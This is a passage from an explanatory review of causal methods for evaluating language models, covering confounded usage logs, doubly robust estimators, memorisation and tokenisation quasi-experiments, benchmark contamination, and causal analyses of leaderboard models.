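| 20 | 20,000 | 0.0140 | 0.0123 | 0.0365 | 0.0133 | 0.0120 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 | 0.0184 | 0.0133 | 0.0128 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 0.0118 | 0.0123 | 0.0124 | 0.0135 | 0.0120 |

With 20 randomised labels, using the log helped, and CVCI had the lowest regret or tied for it. With 200 labels, EXP-Only was slightly ahead. These differences are small. EXP-Only ignores the log, yet its regret with 20 labels was 0.0170 in one row and 0.0140 in the other, so gaps of about 0.003 may be noise.

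OBS-Only did surprisingly well for a method that does not correct for confounding. Regret depends only on which system the estimator ranks first, so a bias that leaves the ranking unchanged does not increase regret. In the worked example too, A's lead in the log is too large, but A is still the better model. A company deciding whether A was worth a higher price would also need to know the size of the lead.

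EXP-Only overtook CVCI under a stricter reward rule, which gave substantial credit only to summaries that were nearly perfect on the criteria each user valued most. EXP-Only's average regret was then 0.0376, compared with 0.0423 for CVCI. Over all 48 settings, CVCI's regret averaged 4.8% above that of the best family in each setting, compared with 7.9% for OBS-Only and 8.8% for EXP-Only.

The coding benchmark used stored patches that various agents had written for real software issues. With the budget fixed at 2,000 log entries and 100 randomised labels, it varied how much the score depended on whether a patch fixed the issue rather than on its size, locality and focus. Representation-EXP did best when fixing the issue had no weight, with regret 0.0039 below the better of OBS-Only and CVCI. When fixing the issue had full weight, its regret was 0.0415 above the better of the two. It had learned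 its description of the patches from features such as size, which are weak evidence of whether a patch works.

No family is best in every application, because the best use of the log depends on the number of randomised labels and how closely patterns in the log match the outcome that matters. In a further test with a known reward function and 20,000 log entries, CVCI had the lowest regret at all six levels of confounding when there were 20 labels, while EXP-Only had the lowest regret at five of the six when there were 100. A company can't tell from these results which family to use, and Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised trial.

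### Doubly robust estimation

Once there is a reward model r̂, the direct way to estimate a model's value is to average r̂ over its replayed outputs. A doubly robust estimator adds a correction from the experiment:

μ̂(a) = (average of r̂ over a's outputs) + (1/n) Σ_j 1{A_j = a} (Y_j − r̂(X_j, M_j)) / p(a)

Here n is the number of randomised requests, 1{A_j = a} equals 1 if request j went to model a and 0 otherwise, and p(a) is the probability of that assignment. The second term estimates the average error in the predictions for model a. Suppose the company in the worked example fits r̂ to the log and predicts 0.74 for A, but A's real scores average 0.66 in a large experiment. The correction is then −0.08 and the final estimate is 0.66. To keep the comparison fair, analysts use cross-fitting, computing each error with a reward model that was not trained on that score.

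The estimator is doubly robust, meaning that it gives the right answer in large samples if either the reward predictions or the assignment probabilities are correct. In an experiment the probabilities are known. The correction adds noise, because for each model it uses only the requests that went to that model. On the summarisation benchmark with 20,000 log entries, the correction reduced OBS-Only's typical error in model values from 0.048 to 0.039, but raised EXP-Only's from 0.084 to 0.161 because EXP-Only had little bias to remove.

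The method can also work on a log alone if a router chose the models. *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) uses it to train a new router from records that contain only the chosen model's result for each query, with assignment probabilities estimated from the log. Suppose the reward model predicts 0.8 for a kind of query on which model A earns 0.6, and the old router sent a quarter of such queries to A. For each query sent to A, the estimate is 0.8 + (0.6 − 0.8)/0.25 = 0. For the rest, it stays at 0.8. The average is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is A's true reward.

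This works only if there is no unmeasured confounding. A router that uses only the recorded features of a query satisfies this condition, but it usually fails when users choose the model themselves. The reward predictions and the estimated probabilities then both omit the same hidden trait, so neither can correct the error in the other.

### Conversations of several turns

Assumption A4 is reasonable for a single answer but fails in a conversation, because the user's messages affect what the model writes later. Suppose demanding users ask for more corrections and also score documents more harshly. They end up with better documents whichever model they use, so harsh judges score a disproportionate share of the good documents. As a result, r* understates the quality of good documents even though the experiment randomised the model, and the first step of the proof no longer holds.

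Replaying a logged conversation with a different model is also unreliable. The user wrote each later message in reply to model A and might have replied differently to model B, so giving B those messages can produce a conversation that would not have happened. Rerunning an agent over many steps raises a similar problem. An analyst can include the conversation so far in X and compare the models on the next answer alone, but this doesn't show which model is better over a whole conversation.

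### Missing ratings and simultaneous releases

Most users never rate anything, and randomising the model doesn't randomise who leaves a rating. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied with model A and 80% with model B, and that 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. Then only 47% of A's ratings and 29% of B's will be positive, which makes both models look worse than they are and inflates A's lead from 10 points to about 19.

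*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) simulated this kind of selection on a public dataset of graded answers. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. The paper's correction groups requests by topic, estimates quality within each topic and weights the topics by their share of all requests. It was off by 4 to 13 points when it started from rough knowledge of how often users leave positive and negative feedback. Without that knowledge, the versions tested were off by 22 to 33 points, because the same data can result from poor answers or from satisfied users rarely leaving ratings.

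Sometimes users have no choice of model because a company releases a new version to everybody at once. Use may then rise because of the publicity. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, proposes comparing people who use the same version for different work. If a release improves coding more than creative writing, programmers get a bigger improvement than novelists. The quality that a user experiences is

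Q = Σ_c w_c q_c

where w_c is the share of the user's work in category c and q_c is the version's quality in that category. Tribbia fixes the shares at their values in the first seven weeks, because users may later move towards whatever a new version does well. In synthetic data with a true effect of 1.0, the estimate was 0.876, and a correction for noise in the shares brought it to 1.017. Using current shares recovered only 62% of the effect. The method assumes that programmers' use would not have grown faster than novelists' anyway, and a test on synthetic data can't show whether real users satisfy that.

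### Training on logged outcomes

Developers can also use logs to train a model, for instance to write headlines that get more clicks. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) warns that a model trained on confounded outcomes may learn the wrong relationship between texts and readers' responses. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, gives the example of holiday rentals. Listings with "affordable" in the title may get more bookings because those rentals are cheaper, and a model trained on those records might describe a luxury villa as affordable.

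To test whether models pick up such patterns, Loghmani used a question-and-answer site for academics where answers posted on Mondays get higher scores, probably because more people visit early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer, which could not have affected the original votes. A small language model trained to imitate the answers used the word "Happy" in 13.7% of its own answers, close to the one in seven expected. Further training on pairs of answers, to make the higher-scoring one more likely, raised this to 21.2%. The bias in the data was slight, since in pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer scored higher only 52% of the time. A control run with the phrase added to random answers would show how much of the rise came from this bias and how much from a general tendency of this kind of training to favour common openings.

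Logged outcomes can still be useful. The news site Upworthy ran thousands of randomised tests of headlines. Loghmani trained one model on these comparisons and another on a mock log that kept one headline at random from each test, with its click rate. On new pairs of headlines, the first scored 0.82 and the second 0.74, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The mock log contained about a quarter as many headlines, so part of the gap may reflect the amount of data. It also lacked the selection bias of a real log, in which editors would have picked the headlines they expected to do best.

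The proposed remedy, DeconfoundLM, assumes that the outcome is a sum:

y = g(text, other features) + h(confounders) + noise

Loghmani estimates h with an instrumental variable, which shifts the confounder but has no other connection with the outcome. The method then subtracts this estimate from the outcome and trains the reward model on the remainder.

The evidence for the correction comes from a simulation with sports headlines. The artificial click score was the headline's sentiment (how positive it was) plus 0.1 times the story's popularity. In the harder version, popularity fell by 10.5 for each unit of sentiment. A headline one unit more positive therefore scored 0.05 lower (1 − 1.05 = −0.05), so the raw data did not show the true benefit of positive headlines.

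| Training signal | Average sentiment, popularity unrelated to sentiment | Average sentiment, popularity falls with sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of existing headlines only) | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| Raw click score | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Raw click score, with popularity as an extra input | 0.802–0.822 | 0.494–0.521 |
| Click score after DeconfoundLM's correction | 0.842 | 0.850 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 0.881 |

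Giving the reward model the popularity figure was not enough in the harder version, probably because popularity already revealed most of the sentiment and the headline added little. Subtracting popularity's effect first worked almost as well as training on the true signal.

The simulation was designed to satisfy the method's assumptions. Real applications need a record of every important confounder, and each confounder's effect has to be a separate term in the sum. The worked example meets neither condition, because the log doesn't record users' taste, and taste changes how much a concise answer is worth to them. Subtracting a fixed amount from each user's scores therefore wouldn't remove the bias.

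## Estimating what training did to a model without retraining it

Usage logs are hard to interpret because users have reasons for choosing a model. Some parts of training are decided without such reasons. A random shuffle determines whether a model reads a document early or late. A developer picks a round number for the vocabulary size, and some word fragments just miss the cutoff. Data collection ends on some date, and a maths problem published a week later is left out. Each of these can create a quasi-experiment, in which an accident or a rule assigns the treatment in a way that permits a fair comparison.

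### The order of the training data

A language model starts with random parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The training program takes a batch of texts, adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model predicts those texts better, and moves on to the next batch. For large models, the program typically goes through the data only once. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

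Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, use these checkpoints to measure memorisation, which they define as the effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that same text. Their outcome is the text's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Values closer to zero mean better predictions. Let Y_c(g) be the log-likelihood at checkpoint c if the model trains on the text at step g, and Y_c(∞) the log-likelihood if it never does. The estimand is

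τ_{g,c} = E[Y_c(g) − Y_c(∞) | G = g]

where G is the step at which the model actually trained on the text. Anyone with the checkpoint can measure the first term. The second is counterfactual, because the model did train on these texts.

The obvious substitute for the second term is the log-likelihood of held-out texts, which the developer kept out of training. This works if chance alone decided which texts to hold out. But developers sometimes remove duplicates from the training data and not from the held-out set, and one set may then be easier to predict than the other. Difference-in-differences allows for such a gap by comparing changes instead of levels:

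τ̂_{g,c} = [Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)]

The bars denote averages over texts, and g − 1 is the last step before the model trained on the batch. Suppose the average log-likelihoods per token are as follows.

| | Just before the batch | At the later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the batch | −2.50 | −2.10 | +0.40 |
| Held-out texts | −2.52 | −2.40 | +0.12 |

The model improved by 0.12 at predicting text in general, so the estimated effect of training on the batch is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28. The model therefore gives a typical token in these texts about 32% more probability than it otherwise would have (e^0.28 ≈ 1.32). Comparing only the later figures would give 0.30, because the batch was slightly easier to predict from the start.

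The estimate depends on two assumptions:

- Parallel trends means that, without training on the batch, its average log-likelihood would have changed by the same amount as that of the held-out texts. Random shuffling makes this plausible.
- No anticipation means that training on the batch has no effect before it happens. This sounds trivial, but copies of the same texts in earlier batches would cause a similar problem, so it helps to use training data without duplicates.

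Both assumptions concern averages, so the result applies to a batch rather than a single document. A recipe might become easier to predict because later batches happened to contain similar recipes, and we couldn't separate that effect from memorisation. Such coincidences tend to average out across many randomly assigned texts, but not for a single text. A publisher therefore can't use this method to find out whether a model memorised a particular novel.

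Other methods can be applied to single documents, but each has limitations. Researchers can train many models with and without the document, but this is expensive and measures the average effect for a type of model instead of the effect in the particular model being studied. Influence functions approximate how the parameters would differ without the document, but the approximation assumes, among other things, that training has fully converged, which is usually untrue of language models. Extraction tests check whether a model can complete a passage from its opening words. They rely on the assumption that the model could not do so without training on the passage, which is reasonable for a long, unusual text but not for a short, predictable one.

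Lesci and colleagues applied their method to Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts at 96 checkpoints. Because the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, the researchers treated all the batches between two checkpoints as a single batch.

Memorisation immediately after training on a batch was strongest early in the run, when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was high. But the models later forgot most of these early texts. By the end of the first pass through the data, many early batches had no statistically detectable effect, while the most recent ones had the largest. Each batch was represented by only about 100 texts, so small effects may have gone unnoticed. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, whereas the smallest retained nothing detectable. The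 pattern in the 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in the largest model well.

These results suggest that developers should put sensitive data early in training. Pythia's developers had found that the order of the training data made no difference, and Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different measures and statistical methods. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) has since supported the quasi-experiment with an experiment that inserted texts at different stages of training in six models. It found that models could forget sensitive text if it did not keep appearing in the training data.

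### A cut-off in the vocabulary

A language model reads and writes tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A program called the tokeniser splits text into these tokens, and might represent "hello" as one token or as "he" followed by "llo". In principle, this choice should not affect the probability the model assigns to the word. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the choice changes that probability.

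Strings that have their own token tend to be more common than strings that don't, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Byte-pair encoding, a popular way of building a vocabulary, makes a better comparison possible. The algorithm starts with single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a preset size, such as 32,000. Running it past that size shows which tokens would have been added next. The 31,990th and 32,010th tokens had similar frequencies when they were merged, but only the 31,990th is in the vocabulary.

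This is a regression discontinuity design. A token's rank is the running variable, the quantity that determines treatment, and the vocabulary size K is the cut-off. The outcome Y is the average log-probability that the model gives to the token's characters in the places where they occur. The estimand is the jump at the cut-off:

ψ = (expected Y just inside the vocabulary) − (expected Y just outside it)

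Very few tokens lie right at the cut-off, so the researchers used a window of 5,000 tokens around it and fitted

Y = f(rank) + ψW + error

where W is 1 for tokens in the vocabulary and 0 for the others, and f is a straight line.

The key assumption is continuity, meaning that average potential outcomes change smoothly with rank at the cut-off, so average outcomes would not jump there if the vocabulary had ended elsewhere. The assumption would fail if, for example, a developer had chosen the vocabulary size to include particular words. Such a choice is unlikely when the size is a round number set in advance.

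In a model with 57 million parameters (not counting those that represent the tokens themselves), strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for those just outside. The difference of 2.88 nats (natural-log units) means that having its own token made a string about 18 times as probable (e^2.88). With WordPiece, another way of building a vocabulary, the effect was up to 2.51 nats, or a factor of about 12. In models with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of about 2.7.

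Some of this advantage exists before training. An untrained model gives each of 32,000 tokens roughly the same probability, so a one-token string has probability 1/32,000 and a two-token string 1/32,000². The gap in log-probability is ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats. In the small model, the gap shrank quickly during the first 2,000 steps but then slowly grew again, even though the model's predictions were improving. The effect was about the same at 340 million parameters as at 850 million, so we can't assume that it will disappear in larger models.

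The estimated effect applies only to tokens near the cut-off, which rank around 32,000th and are fairly rare. We can't use it to predict what would happen if "the" lost its token. Lesci and colleagues think the result may extend further, because log-probability hardly changed with rank inside the window. However, the effect was weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000, where the tokens at the cut-off are more common. This suggests it would also be different for very common words.

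To test the design, they varied the window and the shape of f. The estimates were unstable with windows of fewer than 500 tokens but stable with at least 1,000 on each side, and more flexible curves gave similar results to the straight line. A jump at a rank where no vocabulary ended would also cast doubt on the design.

### Problems published before and after the training cut-off

Benchmark questions often end up in training data, where a model can memorise the answers. Researchers call this contamination. They commonly look for it by comparing a model's results on questions from before and after its training cut-off, the date at which its training data ends.

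*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on 208 forecasting questions and reports that accuracy was 5 to 26 percentage points higher on questions that had resolved before a model's cut-off. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's cut-off, Claude Opus fell from 2nd place to 9th and the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th to 6th. Some of this movement may be noise, because this set is smaller and contains different questions.

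Unlike neighbouring tokens in a vocabulary, older and newer questions may differ in difficulty. The observed gap has two parts:

accuracy before − accuracy after = effect of contamination + difference in difficulty

Suppose a model solves 60% of the older problems and 45% of the newer ones. If it would have solved only 45% of the older problems without having seen them, contamination explains the whole gap. If it would have solved 60% anyway, the gap exists because the newer problems are harder. We can't tell from these scores which explanation is right. Contamination can also be present without any gap if the newer problems are easier.

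*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's success rate was 1.6 points higher in the potentially contaminated period, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 8.5. The interval accounts for chance but not for other differences between the periods, such as the number of papers published, so the paper warns that the interval cannot bound the effect of contamination. More data would narrow the interval but wouldn't remove those differences. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that three models did better overall on competitions from before their cut-offs, but the results were mixed or reversed in some competitions.

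One remedy is a comparison group with the same drift in difficulty but less contamination. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on programming tasks in four languages. The model solved 52.0% of Java tasks from before the cut-off and 32.8% of later ones, and in Scala it solved 35.8% and 21.6%. Its success rate stayed roughly flat in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data. If the newer tasks were harder in every language, all four rates should have fallen. But the rates in OCaml and Haskell were low throughout and had less room to fall, so the parallel-trends assumption is doubtful here.

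Another approach compares problems from the same period that differ in exposure. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) measured how widely programming and maths problems had spread on the code-sharing site GitHub. Among problems from before the cut-off, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of this measure was associated with 4.5% higher odds that GPT-4 would solve a problem from Codeforces and 47.8% higher odds for Project Euler. There was no significant association among problems from after the cut-off. A general rise in difficulty wouldn't explain this, because the comparisons are within periods. The evidence from Project Euler is weaker because only 73 of its problems came after the cut-off.

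The wording of the questions also matters. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions based on physics and maths papers. Across eight models, accuracy averaged 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after the cut-off. When the researchers instead blanked out words in the abstracts of some of the same papers, the three models they tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cut-off. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also scored clearly lower after the cut-off on a well-known set of programming problems, but the drop disappeared when a language model reworded the problems.

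A model may therefore have seen the source even if there is no drop. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers that were certainly in the training data of OLMo 2, a fully open model, and used influence functions to search for the documents that influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. They acknowledge that changes in the papers' difficulty may have affected their results.

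### Changing the training data

Randomly shuffling the training data varies when a model trains on a text, but not how many times it does so or what the text contains. To estimate the effects of repetition or content, researchers usually have to change the data.

*Hubble* compares pairs of models that differ only in some inserted texts. The number of times each text appeared (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256) was chosen at random. In an ordinary training set, a sentence that occurs often may also be simple, so it is hard to tell which property made the model memorise it. Here, the random choice makes repetition independent of simplicity. Wei and colleagues found that memorisation depends on how often a text occurs relative to the size of the training set, so a password that appears once is easier to memorise in a smaller set.

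Training a pair of models for every question would be expensive. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run by changing 1.8% of the data. In one experiment, including benchmark questions four times raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and including them 144 times raised it by 19 points. This approach works only if the experiments don't affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked this by training existing checkpoints further on the experimental data, and found negligible interactions.

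Random insertions can also help correct a contaminated score. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and an uncontaminated model would get 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, or 60% overall. If the model has memorised 25 of the hard questions, it scores 75%. Dropping those 25 leaves 50 correct answers out of 75, or 67%, which is still too high because the remaining questions are easier on average than the full set.

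Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, instead replace suspect answers with a prediction:

corrected score = (1/n) Σ_i [p_i ĉ_i + (1 − p_i) y_i]

Here y_i is 1 if the model answered question i correctly and 0 otherwise, p_i is the estimated probability that the question was in the training data, and ĉ_i is the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without having seen it. With perfect estimates, the example gives 40 + 10 + 25 × 0.4 = 60 correct answers out of 100. The developer learns to estimate p_i by adding some test questions to the training data and observing how the model behaves on them. As few as ten such questions can be enough. The method almost perfectly detects questions that occurred 64 times or more, but is little better than guessing for those that occurred once.

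### Going back to a checkpoint

Memorisation profiles show how training on a text affects the prediction of that text. They don't show which documents taught a model that Paris is the capital of France. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, investigate such questions by editing a short stretch of training data and repeating that part of the training:

1. They choose facts that the model first got right at a certain checkpoint and continued to get right afterwards.
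2. In the data just before that checkpoint, they find the documents that mention both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France".
3. They replace these documents with unrelated ones.
4. They return to the previous checkpoint and train on the edited data, keeping everything else the same.

In OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, this meant replacing between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either part of a fact, 17% to 44% of the data, prevented the learning entirely. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so general damage to the model does not explain the drop. Documents that mention both parts therefore help, but they are not the only source of the knowledge. Some of it may come from earlier batches,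 which the researchers did not edit.

Training twice on identical data gave different results, which Nadkarni and colleagues attribute to the way the work is divided among processors. They had selected questions that the original 1-billion-parameter model answered correctly, so it scored 100% on the selected questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Retraining it on unedited data gave 89.8%, and retraining it without the most relevant documents, which they found by keyword search, gave 76.0%. Removing the documents therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points, whereas a comparison with the original model would have suggested 24.

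Retraining can also test changes that never occurred in the original run. The researchers retrained models on documents about gender-stereotyped professions after changing the pronouns to the less stereotypical gender, and the models' bias decreased. No analysis of the original checkpoints could have estimated this effect, because no batch had been edited this way. However, the retraining covered only 150 or 500 steps early in training, and its effects might fade later, as early memorisation did in Pythia.

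### How many examples a model needs

Researchers often estimate how much data a model needs for a skill by comparing how common different skills are in its training data with how well it performs them. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, show how misleading this can be. They use artificial languages, each produced by a probabilistic finite automaton, a set of states with random moves between them that each write a symbol. Let N be the number of times a chosen symbol appears in the training data, and M the trained model's error on that symbol. They compare

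E[M | N = n] with E[M | do(N = n)]

They estimate the left-hand quantity by generating data from many automata and looking at the cases where the symbol happened to appear n times. They estimate the right-hand quantity by making every automaton produce the symbol exactly n times. The automaton is a confounder because it affects both how often the symbol appears and how hard the language is to learn.

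With random automata of 50 states and 10 symbols, more examples reduced the error when the researchers set the number of examples themselves. In the unforced data, where they did not set it, the error rose until around 250 examples and then fell. The misleading rise occurred because automata that rarely produce a symbol also tend to be easier to learn.

Because they ran both procedures, they could measure the bias directly, which is impossible with observational data alone. Their method needs a property that a program can count exactly, but for most skills in ordinary text, researchers would have to rely on approximate labels.

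### What developers disclose

All these methods depend on access to material from the training process. Difference-in-differences needs checkpoints and the order of the training data. Retraining from a checkpoint also needs the data itself and the optimiser state, the stored values the training program uses to calculate its next adjustment to the model. For the vocabulary study, researchers had to train their own models because even open projects such as Pythia and OLMo typically don't publish which tokens narrowly missed the vocabulary.

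Developers of closed models seldom disclose any of this, so outsiders often know only the cut-off date. Even that is imprecise, because they cannot tell from it which documents the model trained on.

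## Explaining capabilities by comparing many public models

Outsiders who cannot see a developer's training records can still test its finished models. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks when it stopped taking submissions in March 2025. The models differ in size, training data and design, so a researcher might treat them as a sample, like the patients in a medical survey, and try to work out which differences explain their scores.

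However, nobody assigned these differences at random. A developer with a large budget may choose a bigger model, cleaner data and newer methods all at once, so comparing large and small models also compares their data and methods.

Many of the models are also related because they share a base model, which is the product of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. Once a developer publishes a base model, anyone can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. The fine-tuned versions inherit much of the base model's ability, which makes the base model a confounder. Suppose the models fine-tuned from base model P score about 60 on reasoning and 50 on maths, those fine-tuned from base model Q score about 40 and 20, and the two scores are unrelated within each group. In the pooled data, models that reason better are also better at maths, even though fine-tuning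 that improved reasoning did not tend to improve maths.

### Prediction without a causal claim

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the scale of its training, often measured by compute, the number of arithmetic operations. Researchers usually fit one to a single family of models that share a recipe, but a family typically has only three to five sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pooled 77 base models from 21 families. They assumed that the same few capabilities determine performance in every family, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities:

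S_m ≈ θ_f log(C_m) + ν_f

σ⁻¹(E_m) ≈ β·S_m + α

Here S_m is a short list of capability scores for model m, C_m is its training compute, and E_m is its error rate on the task of interest. The function σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the logistic function σ. Each model family f has its own θ_f and ν_f, while β and α are the same for all families.

Ruan and colleagues obtained the capability scores by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. Three sums accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. They used the second equation to predict performance on complex tasks from simple benchmarks. When fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5, it accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

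Programming ability had a large weight in that prediction, but this doesn't show that training on more code would produce better agents. The fit could look the same if developers who add code also tend to add other data that helps agents. Training on the answers to a programming benchmark would raise a model's predicted performance as an agent without making it a better agent. The family terms θ_f and ν_f can't isolate the effect of a design choice either, because they combine the effects of everything the family has in common.

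### Ninety-two base models

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, recorded the design choices individually. They catalogued 92 base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, mostly from 2019 to 2024, and left out fine-tuned versions. For each model they noted architectural details and the shares of training data that came from web pages, code, books, reference works and academic texts. Because many developers don't publish these shares, the researchers also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt, and used a language model to sort the texts into the same categories. For models whose true share of web data was available, the correlation between that share and the share of web-like text they generated was 0.92.

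They then trained a regression model to predict scores on 12 benchmarks, first using only the numbers of parameters and training tokens, then adding other features. The extra features reduced the average error on held-out models by 3% to 28%. The largest improvement was on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 percentage points.

Models with more than about 20–25% code in their training data did better at programming but worse on several language benchmarks, and a share of 15–25% seemed a reasonable compromise. Models that produced more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Architectural choices unrelated to size made little difference.

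These are associations, and Liu and colleagues say that causal claims would need experiments. Popular data mixtures and architectures change over time, so the share of code, for example, may partly reflect a model's age. Developers may also release only the models that turn out well, and no correction can recover the results of the unreleased ones. The architectural effects remained small after the researchers corrected for one form of publication bias, the tendency of noisy estimates to look large.

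As a check, they trained models with 460 million parameters on mixtures with different shares of code and web data. The results mostly agreed with the regression, except on TruthfulQA, where accuracy followed the expected trend but a second measure was slightly better with 50% web data than with 30%. These runs are better causal evidence than the regression, but the models were small and trained on only 10 billion tokens each, a tenth of the planned length, so the best mixture for a large model could differ.

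### Looking for causes among capabilities

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, ask whether improving one capability of a model also improves another. Their data cover more than 1,500 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, grouped by base model. The six benchmarks are:

- BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks
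- MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of many subjects
- GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions
- MuSR, which tests reasoning in several steps
- IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit
- MATH Level 5, which has hard competition problems

The analysis depends on two hypotheses. One is that a few hidden capability factors z determine the benchmark scores x in the same way for every base model, so that x ≈ Gz with a single matrix G. The other is that, among the descendants of any one base model, the factors follow a linear structural causal model:

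z_i = Σ_j w_ij z_j + s_i ε_i

The sum runs over the factors that directly affect factor i. The sources ε_i are independent of one another and represent what fine-tuning changed, and each s_i scales the effect of ε_i. The weights w_ij may differ between base models, but the order of the factors must be the same for all of them.

Differences between base models help reveal that order. Suppose there are only two factors, reasoning r and instruction following f, and two benchmarks measure them directly. Reasoning affects instruction following, with f = 0.5r + ε₂ among the descendants of base model P and f = 2r + ε₂ among those of Q. Independent component analysis finds combinations of scores that are statistically independent, provided the sources are not normally distributed. It finds r and f − 0.5r for P, and r and f − 2r for Q.

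With P alone, an analyst could treat r and f − 0.5r as two unrelated capabilities and draw no arrow between them. But the factors must be the same for both base models, and only r appears in both results, so instruction following depends on reasoning. If the arrow pointed the other way, f would appear in both results instead of r.

Jin and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Component Analysis, finds the combination that all the base models share, removes its contribution from the others, and looks for the next shared combination. Real data never fit perfectly, so the method tries every ordering and keeps the one with the least "inexactness", which is zero when the recovered sources are fully independent.

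Even perfect data would not fully determine the factors. In the example, f + 3r would serve as the second factor just as well as f. Jin and colleagues chose the version of each factor that best matched a single benchmark, which partly explains why the factors and benchmarks match so closely.

They found a chain of three factors, in which each affects the next. The first mainly combines BBH and MMLU-Pro, and they interpret it as general problem solving. They interpret the second as instruction following. The third, mathematical reasoning, is almost identical to the MATH score. A one-point rise in the second factor raises the third by 0.27 to 0.31 points in the two Llama base models and by 0.54 to 0.59 in the two Qwen models.

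Jin and colleagues selected these four base models from the eight most common on the leaderboard. They kept the five whose scores varied in similar ways, then dropped Qwen2-7B because the other four fitted better without it. The inexactness was then only 0.04, but this is weaker evidence because they chose the base models partly for how well they fitted.

### Checking the chain

The researchers tested whether instruction following affects maths ability by fine-tuning four base models on IFEval's prompts, with answers written by GPT-4. Gemma-2-9B was not among the base models used to find the causal chain.

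| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 55% | 29% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 63% | 13% | 12% |

Maths scores improved in the two Qwen models but not in Llama or Gemma. Jin and colleagues see this as support for the causal arrow, since its estimated weight is larger for Qwen. Taken literally, though, their estimates imply gains of about 9 points for Llama-3-8B and 11 for each Qwen model, far more than the table shows. Some of the rise in IFEval scores may also come from memorisation, because the models were trained on the test's prompts.

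Other people's instruction-tuned versions of these models did improve at maths, with an average of 55% for Qwen2.5-14B. Jin and colleagues left out versions specialised for maths, but the training data for the remaining versions may still have included maths problems.

The first factor measured general problem solving until the researchers added two more base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Models then scored high on it if they were good at general reasoning but poor at instruction following and maths. The new base models had only 65 and 94 descendants, so sampling error may have contributed to this change. The arrow from the second factor to the third remained, with weights of 0.12 to 0.19 for Llama models and 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen models.

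That arrow was less stable when Jin and colleagues removed models that scored worse on average than their own base model. They report the same overall pattern, but the inexactness rose to 0.13 and the arrow's weight no longer had the same sign in all four base models.

The method can also produce implausible orderings. It placed college maths before elementary and high-school maths when applied to exam scores from all three levels.

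### Can anyone change a single factor?

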